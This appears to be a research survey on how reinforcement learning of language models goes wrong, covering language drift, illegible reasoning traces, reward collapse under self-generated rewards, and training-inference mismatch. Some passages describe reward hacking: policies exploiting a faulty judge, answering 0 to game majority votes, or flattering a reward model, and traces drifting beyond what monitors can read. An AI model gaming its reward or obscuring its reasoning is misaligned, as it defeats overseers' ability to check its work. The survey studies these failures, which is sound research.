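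A very small game shows how a word can end up with the opposite meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, consider an instructor that sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue", and an executor that pushes one of the two buttons. The reward depends on the shape and the button. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the right message and q the probability that the executor takes it literally. The pair succeeds if both do so or if neither does, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Gradient training therefore gives

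change in p ∝ q − ½
change in q ∝ p − ½

Adding the two lines shows that p + q − 1 keeps its sign and moves away from zero. Suppose the executor usually takes messages literally (q = 0.7) but the instructor usually sends the wrong one (p = 0.2). Then p + q − 1 starts at −0.1, and both probabilities eventually reach zero, so the pair succeeds every time but uses "push red" to mean "push blue".

Jacob and colleagues prove that a second task can prevent this. They add a second instructor that shares the executor but whose task reverses the correct buttons. If both instructors start with the same p, any change in how the executor reads messages helps one as much as it hurts the other, so at first only the instructors adapt. An executor that starts with q above ½ then always keeps the literal meanings.

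The proof covers only agents with one parameter each, but multitasking also helped in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the instructor picks from 500 human-written commands. When paired with an instructor trained only to imitate people, executors trained on three variants of the game won 60.7% of their games, compared with 48.4% for executors trained on one. Executors trained on one variant sometimes built spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen, which gave them an advantage because spearmen are slightly stronger in that game.

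In all these games, the reward scores only the outcome, not the message. If both agents swap the meanings of two words, the reward stays the same, so it does not correct meanings that have shifted. Language can drift even when the reward measures the outcome perfectly, and the German translations did improve as the English got worse. Several of the remedies tie the message to something that does not adapt along with the agents, such as photographs, a frozen listener or a fixed body of human text.

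### Mixed languages in reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a trace, the working that comes before its final answer, and then reads it to produce the answer. The trace is in effect a message from the model to itself. The model uses the same weights to write and read the trace, so the writing and reading change together, and a reward for correct answers does not depend on the trace's wording.

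*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with rewards for correct answers and a simple format. The model's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training included a small KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty could not keep the model near its original language over 10,400 steps.

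For the later model R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable traces and then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

This made the traces more readable. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so a nonsensical trace written entirely in English would receive the maximum reward.

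*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) argues that mixing languages helps models reason. The researchers gave the MATH-500 problems in Chinese to models at different stages of training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on human examples and preferences, switched languages on 8.8% of the problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards, did so on 77.4%. In checkpoints of another model, mixing increased as reinforcement learning went on. Responses that mixed languages received higher rewards than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO made them more likely. Contrary to DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems (10.9%) than R1 (27.1%), possibly because the researchers always took the most likely token.

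They then blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. Neither result measures what a model would lose by training in one language from the start, because the restriction forces a model that has learned to mix languages to reason in an unfamiliar way. DeepSeek's comparison comes closer to measuring that loss, and it found a smaller one.

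Other evidence for a benefit is weak. *x1* (2026) compared a multilingual reasoning model with the model it came from. On competition problems, responses that mixed languages more than the original model's had a net benefit of 0.85%, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less. On easier problems the figures were almost equal, at 0.26% and 0.21%. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder tasks, which could mean that mixing helps or that models drift between languages when they struggle. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, as expected if training scores only the answer.

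### Does unreadable text do useful work?

A bilingual person can still read text that mixes two languages. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give examples of stranger text. The mildest is the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, which write "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" instead of "Only owners can merge". The most extreme are fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which the evaluation organization METR found in the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

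Such text could be an efficient code or just a habit that training never discouraged. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an online essay about reasoning traces, argues that it is a habit in OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word would serve little purpose in an efficient code.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported unreadable passages inside otherwise valid traces from several frontier models. Removing these passages lowered accuracy considerably, which suggests that the models were using them. Part of this evidence has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code for DeepSeek-R1 with a different hosting company. Both runs covered 100 graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o rated how illegible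 each trace was. The average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces rated 7 or higher fell from 20% to zero. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun.

The nonsense in R1's traces therefore probably came from a faulty setup at the first host, not from training. Jose agreed that this had contaminated his results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He still thinks the illegible text was somewhat useful to the models. The rerun is compatible with this, because illegible text could be more useful than no text but less useful than plain English. He tested the second comparison with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

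### What a reward for correct answers permits

Sullivan and Koller ask whether training on correct answers can by itself produce drift. They define the drift of a policy π as its KL divergence from human language, averaged over prompts x:

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here z is the trace, y is the final answer, and P_human is the distribution of text people would write. Nobody can compute P_human, but the proofs only assume that it exists and gives every possible text nonzero probability.

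Sullivan and Koller state in Theorem 1 that a reward for correct answers permits unlimited drift. They model a training run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they take the trace that a person would be least likely to write, attach the correct answer, and move probability from the initial policy to this response. The expected reward does not fall, while the probability of every other trace approaches zero and LD grows without bound.

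This shows that such a sequence exists, but not whether training would follow it. The proof also works if one picks the trace that people are *most* likely to write, since all other traces still lose their probability. A policy that always gave the same textbook solution would therefore also have unlimited drift, even though anyone could read its output. A policy that wrote nonsense in one response out of ten and otherwise wrote exactly as people do would have a drift of only about 0.11 nats. LD mainly measures how unlikely human text has become under the policy, so it rises when entropy collapses but can stay low when the policy occasionally writes gibberish.

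With a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, the optimal policy preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. The language of correct traces therefore stays the same, and unusual wording becomes more common only if it leads to correct answers more often.

According to Theorem 2, supervised training on example traces can cause only a finite amount of drift. The loss in supervised training is the average of −log π over the examples, which becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to text that the examples could contain. The limit on drift may be too large to matter in practice, because it depends on the largest ratio, across all texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

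### Thirty runs on school mathematics

To find out when drift happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions. They did five supervised runs and five reinforcement learning runs with the GRPO variant DAPO on each model. They expected drift when a model has to learn a task from scratch, and little drift when training only has to bring out an ability it already has.

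They measured legibility as a substitute for LD. Three other small models read the first 0% to 90% of a trace, in steps of 10%, without seeing the question, and predicted the final answer. The more often their predictions matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, the more legible the trace. The last two columns compare reinforcement learning with supervised training by the area under the curve of differences. Negative values mean that the traces from reinforcement learning were less legible.

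| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

After answering, the untrained models went on to invent further questions, and the checker counted only the last answer. In another 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was correct but a later one replaced it, so about two thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had such answers in only 6% and 2% of cases, so they had to learn more. The results match the prediction, and comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that weaker models just write worse traces.

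The models' answers also depended on the content of their reasoning traces. When the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the probability the model assigned to its original answer fell in every run.

However, the experiment compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on human-written solutions, rather than with the models before training, so some of the difference may come from supervised training making traces clearer. Task novelty also varied only between models. Qwen, the only model with an existing ability, was also the largest and most accurate, so another difference between Qwen and the other models would explain the results equally well.

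The legibility score also depends on where in the trace the answer becomes clear. The published Llama traces are wordy but mostly readable. In one, the model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", but $100 is the price of grooming the dog. In another, it calculates "2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the subtraction but gives the right number of jewels. As Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, these slips of meaning are much milder than the fragments from GPT-5.

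Sullivan and Koller repeated the test with readers that had the same training as the model that wrote the trace but a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, the differences were −0.17 and −0.09, so models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's traces than models trained on examples. They conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, which would make a sister model an unreliable monitor. But the supervised models had all imitated the same solutions, so they would probably share a style even if reinforcement learning caused little drift. Qwen also showed the opposite result, with a difference of +0.56 in favor of reinforcement learning.

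### Does readable reasoning cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller's most worrying claim is that developers cannot limit drift without limiting reward. Theorem 3 supports this by showing that for every cap on LD, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the correct answer. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give other answers and it never does. Mixing a little of this policy into any other raises the reward, so the best policy under a given cap can always earn more by exceeding that cap.

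The drift in this proof need not affect the trace at all. Suppose that after any trace, people give the correct answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model writes exactly the traces that people write and only becomes more certain of the correct answer:

| Model's accuracy | LD (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

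In this example, LD grows without limit even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same. The loss from capping LD can also be tiny, since a cap of 1.06 nats loses at most one correct answer in a million. The theorem proves that there is a loss but does not quantify it.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the answers alone can account for the drift, but maintain that it is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept to humanlike traces would have to give correct answers after faulty reasoning, so its words could no longer have their usual meaning. Sullivan and Koller overlook the possibility that a model writes a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of. The model's LD would be high because people rarely write that argument, but they could easily read it.

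Experiments have given mixed results on whether keeping a model's language readable lowers its reward. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly reduced coding performance, and heavy imitation of human text lowered the German score in Lu and colleagues' translation game. But in Lee and colleagues' game, the rewards for natural and accurate English raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the trade-off in a reasoning model but plan to in a later version of their paper.

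## Why collapse comes suddenly: amplification and feedback

Several of the runs described so far trained normally for hundreds of steps and then failed within a few dozen. This can happen without any change in the reward or the optimizer, because a rare behavior that grows by a steady percentage each step is hard to notice until it is common. The growth can also speed up if the reward depends on what the policy already writes.

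### Steady growth that looks like a break

Suppose a rare kind of response, such as an empty answer that a faulty judge accepts, always earns more than the alternatives. Under the natural policy gradient, each step adds the same amount to the logarithm of this exploit's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else). The odds therefore grow by the same percentage at every step. At 10% per step, an exploit that starts in one rollout in a million spreads like this:

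| Share of rollouts with the exploit | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.1% | 72 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 24 |
| 1% to 10% | 25 |
| 10% to 90% | 46 |

After about 120 steps, the exploit appears in one rollout in ten, and 46 steps later it appears in nine in ten. If the exploit always gives wrong answers and the policy otherwise solves 60% of its problems, accuracy falls from 54% to 6% over those 46 steps. This drop meets the threshold YSS and colleagues use to define collapse, a halving within 50 steps. Yet the pressure on the policy is constant throughout, and the log-odds of the exploit rise in a straight line.

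The ordinary policy gradient sharpens the contrast because it also scales each change by the probability of the choice. With one exploit and one alternative, the exploit's share then takes 34 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 1% as from 10% to 90%. Chance also affects the timing, so two runs with identical settings can collapse at quite different times. With eight rollouts per prompt, an exploit with a 0.1% share appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, but when it does appear, GRPO gives it a large advantage because it is the group's only success.

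### When the policy sets its own reward

With an intrinsic reward, which responses score highest depends on the policy's own habits. Under majority voting, as noted earlier, each round of training that fully maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). He and colleagues show that repeated rounds drive this answer's share toward 100%, right or wrong, as long as it remains the majority answer. At β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training steps achieve only part of each increase, so these figures are an upper limit on how fast the share grows.

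The calculation also measures the KL penalty relative to the policy at the start of each round. If it used the frozen original model instead, the share would stop rising at 80% when β is 1, but would reach practically 100% at β = 0.001, a common value.

To see whether such training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

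### How each reward formula fails in its own way

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. All five repeated the pattern described earlier for majority voting, which lasted about 1,000 steps at best: early gains, then a decline that better settings mostly just delayed. The failures took different forms:

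| Reward | How it is computed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Average next-token entropy, with a minus sign | Text became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the sampled tokens | Text became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the next-token distribution | Slow decline |
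| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |

The first formula favors short answers because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.005 for a 50-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so the shorter answer's reward is almost 200 times larger.

Averaging removes this bias but creates another, because predictable padding raises the average and masks the uncertain steps of the real solution. For example, if a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.3 and the model adds 900 tokens of a repeated phrase at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.039.

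Majority voting scores only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward predictable wording, but training on it can still fail badly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a response from a model trained this way that correctly works out the answer as 142, then gives 0 as its final answer. If every rollout ends in 0, every rollout matches the majority and is rewarded. The paper's entropy-trained model repeated itself until it reached the token limit, as He and colleagues' results would suggest.

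The two groups disagree about which rewards are safest. Self-certainty was among the slowest to decline in He and colleagues' comparison. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems, self-certainty produced the lowest GSM8K score of three intrinsic rewards, 44.8%, compared with 64.1% for majority voting and 82.8% for token-level entropy. The reward's formula seems to determine how a run fails more reliably than it determines when the run fails.

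Some rewards based on the policy's own judgment do recover. In another experiment by He and colleagues, the model wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then checked its own answers. Checking an answer in this task is much easier than finding one. The reward's accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the policy found wrong answers that passed the check, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. With the base model, this recovery occurred under only one of two checking prompts.

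### Why collapse needs many problems

Collapse seems to involve more than growing surer of wrong answers. If that were the only cause, collapse should also happen on small training sets, but He et al. found that it does not. They trained with majority voting on 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on separate competition problems had improved.

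He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes answers to a small set of problems without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved only 0.057 nats from the original model, and the one trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far. This account describes the difference but doesn't explain why training on a larger set should shift all answers in the same direction.

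Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. Each problem in his model has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + for problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i belongs to that problem alone, while v is common to all of them. In a language model, v might be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. The coupling λ is the strength of its effect. The policy samples three answers per problem and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. If p is the probability of +, the average push on z is

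F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 50%, 0.005 at 51% and 0.058 at 62%, and it peaks at 0.096 at 79%. On an undecided problem, p therefore changes slowly at first and then faster, unlike the exploit with constant growth.

Suppose half the problems lean toward + and the other half lean equally strongly toward −, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance moves v slightly toward +, the problems leaning toward + move up the curve and push harder, while those leaning toward − push less hard, so v moves further toward +. Once the preferred answers pass 79%, the curve slopes downward and the common bias fades again.

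The outcome depends on which process is faster. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives a contribution from every problem. A larger training set keeps individual problems undecided for longer, which gives the common bias more time to grow. If the bias starts at size δ and the preferred answers start with log-odds a, it takes over when the number of problems exceeds about

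N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F* / F(a)))

where F* is the maximum push of 0.096. At a = 0.5, the preferred answers start at 62%, F(a) is 0.0576 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the critical number is about 900 problems at λ = 0.1 and about 220 at λ = 0.2.

The formula is only approximate, because the bias determines the outcome as soon as it outweighs the minority's initial preference. Solving Ding's equations numerically without sampling noise gives a threshold of about 700 problems for the first case. In full simulations, where random sampling supplied the initial bias, the threshold was 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below that threshold but fell to 50% above it, because every problem ended with the same answer, while the majority reward approached 1. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, and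 the first 100 of 300 passes through the data determined which happened.

The simulations confirmed two other predictions. When all preferred answers started above 79%, none of them changed, even with thousands of problems and ten times as much training. Batch size had little effect, since increasing it sixteenfold only about doubled the critical number.

### Testing the shared bias in networks

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks trained briefly on correct answers, then continued with majority voting alone. In one version, Ding ran the network on the digits in both orders and subtracted the two outputs, which cancels any bias shared by all inputs. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed. When he added back a strong enough shared bias, 335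 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that the shared bias causes the collapse in these networks.

His forecasts were less successful. Ding measured the coupling in each network before the majority-vote training and used simulations to predict the outcome of 924 runs. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. For each combination of network and training-set size, he checked whether the forecast correctly predicted if most runs would collapse. It was right for 71% of the combinations, slightly less often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The forecasts did rank the runs well, mainly because they correctly predicted that networks without a common bias would be safe. For one ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth of the bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason for such errors is that the coupling changes during training,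 though it changed little in the ordinary networks.

Removing the common bias did not keep the answers correct. Ding added a bonus for using + and − equally often across a batch. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended up giving every problem the same answer, but their accuracy still fell to chance. The networks had settled on some other rule that split the problems evenly but was unrelated to the task.

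Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The jump that He and colleagues saw between 128 and 512 problems fits Ding's formula for suitable values of λ and δ, but nobody has measured those values in such a model. Hwang and Hwang (2026) provide some more direct evidence in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and its answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter. The final answer of 0 after correct working could be another case of a common bias, although a single response isn't enough to establish that.

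### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang leave out the coupling between problems and study what keeps a policy giving several answers to one problem. In their simplest case, each answer's reward is proportional to its current share, and a pull of strength c moves the policy toward giving all n answers equally often. Below c = 1/n, the policy always comes to favor one answer. Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), it always eventually gives all answers equally often. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

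For ten answers, these limits are 0.1 and 0.278. If c drops from just above 0.1 to just below it, a policy that gave each answer 10% of the time shifts to giving one answer 90% of the time. Raising c back to 0.11 does not undo the change, because that answer keeps its lead until c exceeds 0.278. A smaller c is therefore enough to prevent collapse early on. If the leading answer has a 15% share and the others are equal, a c of 0.142 stops it from taking over, but at a 30% share c must be 0.233.

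A common remedy is a bonus for rare answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the majority answer and receive a reward of 1, while the eighth gives another answer and receives 0. A bonus of −c · log(the answer's share of the group) adds c · log(8/7) to each of the seven and c · log 8 to the eighth. The rare answer gets the higher total reward if c · log 7 exceeds 1, which requires c > 0.514. For a group of G rollouts in which one answer differs from the rest, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

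GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens the gap between the two kinds of rollout from 1 to 3.02. If the program adds the bonus after this division, the threshold near collapse rises to 1.55. The threshold is somewhat lower, about 1.38, for a policy that still gives varied answers.

To test the prediction, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. With c = 0.6, at most 2% collapsed when the bonus came before the division, compared with 62% to 77% when it came after. In further runs, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 with the bonus before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 with it after, as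 predicted.

Preventing collapse did not make the model much more accurate:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts | Correct when a separate model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% | not reported here | 60.3% |
| Majority voting | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority voting with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved correct answers that majority voting lost, but it eliminated nearly all of the gain on single attempts. When a separate model picked the answer, the untrained model did best. Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus treating all answers alike can't change their order when each problem is trained in isolation. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but something else has to identify that answer as correct.

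### More votes, slower voters and damage to other skills

Collecting more rollouts per problem did not prevent collapse in *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), though it should make the majority vote less noisy. The paper tested 16 to 128 rollouts with Qwen3-4B-Base. The best checkpoint scored 75.2% on MATH-500 with 16 rollouts, 79.2% with 64 and 76.2% with 128. According to the paper's list of contributions, more rollouts worsen the collapse, but its abstract and training curves indicate that they delay it.

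Evidence on the number of samples is also mixed. He et al. found that collapse came sooner with 32 rollouts than with 8. In Ding's simulations with GRPO, increasing the samples from 3 to 16 raised the critical number of problems from 548 to 1,557. A larger vote may have two opposing effects, since it picks out the leading answer more reliably, even if that answer is wrong, but also averages out the noise from which a common bias grows.

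Collapse can damage skills that the training did not involve. Bai and colleagues trained only on mathematics, without correct answers, and compared the best checkpoint with the last:

| Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.5% | 79.2% | 47.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9% | 35.0% | 25.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.6% | 19.7% | 16.1% |

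The final GPQA score is close to 25%, the expected score from random guessing on its four-option questions. Programming scores fell less and stayed well above their starting level.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that damage to other skills is small at first. With Qwen3-4B-Base, majority voting scored 28 points lower than their most stable single method on GSM8K, but less than half a point lower on LiveCodeBench and level on a test of following instructions. These scores probably come from checkpoints before the worst of the decline, since a model that answered 0 to everything would fail MATH-500, and the majority-voting model scored 73.4%. Not every loss comes from collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B's score for following instructions fell from 57.3% to 48.0% with majority voting on one set of problems, and to 47.5% when the rewards used correct answers.

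Both groups stabilized training by making the voter change more slowly than the policy. Bai and colleagues take a quarter of the votes from a second model, whose weights are a running average of the policy's. They also discard unusually low-entropy responses. With both changes, the last checkpoint scored 79.75% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues take all the votes from the slow model. A frozen voter also gave stable labels, but the labels did not improve during training, and the final scores were mostly lower.

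In another method from Zhang and colleagues, the model answers each question and a reworded copy of it, and the majority answer to one version becomes the label for the other. Training was stable on one set of mathematics problems and collapsed on another. The current policy produced the answers to both versions, so a bias common to all problems could affect both sets of answers.

A slow voter still follows the policy, so it may delay the feedback without ending it. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the voter moves 1% of the way toward the policy at the first step but only about 0.01% by the last. Training may therefore have been stable late in the run because the voter had almost stopped moving. Finding out would require longer runs with a voter that keeps learning.

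### Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

Feedback can also arise with learned rewards. To limit overoptimization, developers often collect new judgments on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them. This fills gaps in the data, but it also lets the policy's responses influence its future rewards.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate what ordinary training leaves out. Let J be the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, θ the policy's weights, and φ* the weights of the reward model after retraining on the policy's responses. The full gradient is

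dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ*) · (dφ*/dθ)

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term accounts for how the policy's responses change the next reward model, and thereby the policy's later rewards. Gauthier and colleagues argue that without this term the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce those errors.

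Computing the second term exactly is impractical for a large reward model. Their approximation, for a reward model that learns numerical scores, considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score r:

corrected reward = r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

U is the response's true quality, the squared gradient ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training moves the score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward for an overrated response, because accurate feedback would soon lower its score, and raises the reward for an underrated one. True quality is normally unknown, so a second version estimates the error from successive reward models. If a response's score has just fallen, that counts as evidence that the reward model still overrates it.

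The approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term favors any response that raises later rewards when used in retraining, and a response can do that by misleading the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can get its reward model to overrate it. The approximation avoids this incentive only if the new judgments are accurate, because retraining then moves each score toward its true value.

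In a small simulation with a known best answer, the ordinary policy approached that answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. However, the correction used the true quality of each response, information the ordinary policy lacked.

The same advantage complicates their test with a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, each time generating eight responses and training on the one with the highest score. Another language model supplied the preferences. A separate judge then compared the trained models on 817 questions about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training 63.2% of the time. The version that estimated the error won 242 comparisons and lost 201, or 54.6%, with 374 ties. These results show a modest benefit at the end of training, but not whether the ordinary policy had collapsed.

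The simulations also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to use a larger reward model. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and enlarging it could substantially improve ordinary training. A larger reward model similarly stabilized Nvidia's runs.

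## Collapse that the reward did not cause

A run can collapse even if every reward it receives is correct. The mathematics runs of YSS and colleagues collapsed this way unless a filter removed the updates that raised entropy. Researchers have traced many such failures to two features of training systems. Most systems generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and many also train on rollouts from an outdated version of the policy.

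### Two engines with the same weights

An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but give slightly different probabilities to the same token, a difference called the training-inference mismatch. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5. The inference engine writes one token at a time while the training engine processes a whole response at once, so they add numbers in different orders.

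The update rule assumes that the policy being updated also generated the rollouts. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each sampled token still gets a push upward. With a single policy, these pushes cancel on average because likely tokens get frequent small pushes and unlikely tokens get rare large ones. When separate engines handle inference and training, the average push on a token's logit is q − p, where q is the token's probability in the inference engine and p is its probability in the training engine. If p is 0.50 and q is 0.51, the average push is +0.01, which moves p toward q.

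This would do no harm if the inference engine stayed fixed, since p would rise to 0.51 and stop. But the program copies the new weights to it after each update. Suppose there are two possible tokens and rounding in that engine always adds 0.04 to the first one's logit. By the time p reaches 0.51, q has moved to 0.52, so p keeps rising. Marek and Ryabinin call this push "drift". It depends on the average reward but not on which responses earned it. GRPO's comparison within groups reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The first part of a response can already make success likely or unlikely, so the expected advantage at that point is not zero.

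An experiment with deliberate mismatch supports this account. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, and generated rollouts with a slightly altered copy of the weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the copy stayed fixed. When the copy was updated to follow the trained model, those rewards gave the least stable training of the three schemes they tried. The harm therefore seems to come more from this feedback than from the size of the mismatch.

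### Why long responses make it worse

Each token the inference engine writes becomes part of the text it continues, so small differences between the two engines accumulate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that after t tokens, the engines' distributions over the text so far differ by at most tΔ, where Δ is the largest share of next-token probability that the engines place differently. With Δ = 0.0001, the limit is 10% after 1,000 tokens and 40% after 4,000.

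The gradient adds up one contribution per token, and the possible error in each contribution grows with the token's position. For a response of T tokens and rewards of 0 or 1, this gives

size of the gradient error ≤ 2BΔ · T²

where B limits how strongly any one token's log-probability depends on the weights. Quadrupling the length raises the limit sixteenfold. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. The gradient itself is also a sum over T tokens, so relative to the largest possible gradient the limit grows only in proportion to T.

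### A reference system without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether mismatch alone can make training collapse. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, that shares its model code with the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, however many responses it processes at once. The two engines therefore compute exactly the same probabilities. The researchers then compared VeXact with vLLM, using the same reward, model and data.

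The first comparison used the plain policy gradient with one update per batch, so neither clipping nor stale rollouts could have caused the collapse. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on the 2024 AIME from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since both runs used the same reward function, a flaw in that function cannot explain why only one of them failed.

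GRPO failed too. Its importance ratio needs each token's probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, which can be recomputed with the training engine or taken from the inference engine. When training Qwen3-1.7B with VeXact, where these two probabilities are identical, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. With vLLM's own probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. Training was also more stable with VeXact in tests with two other random seeds, a Llama model and a different set of problems.

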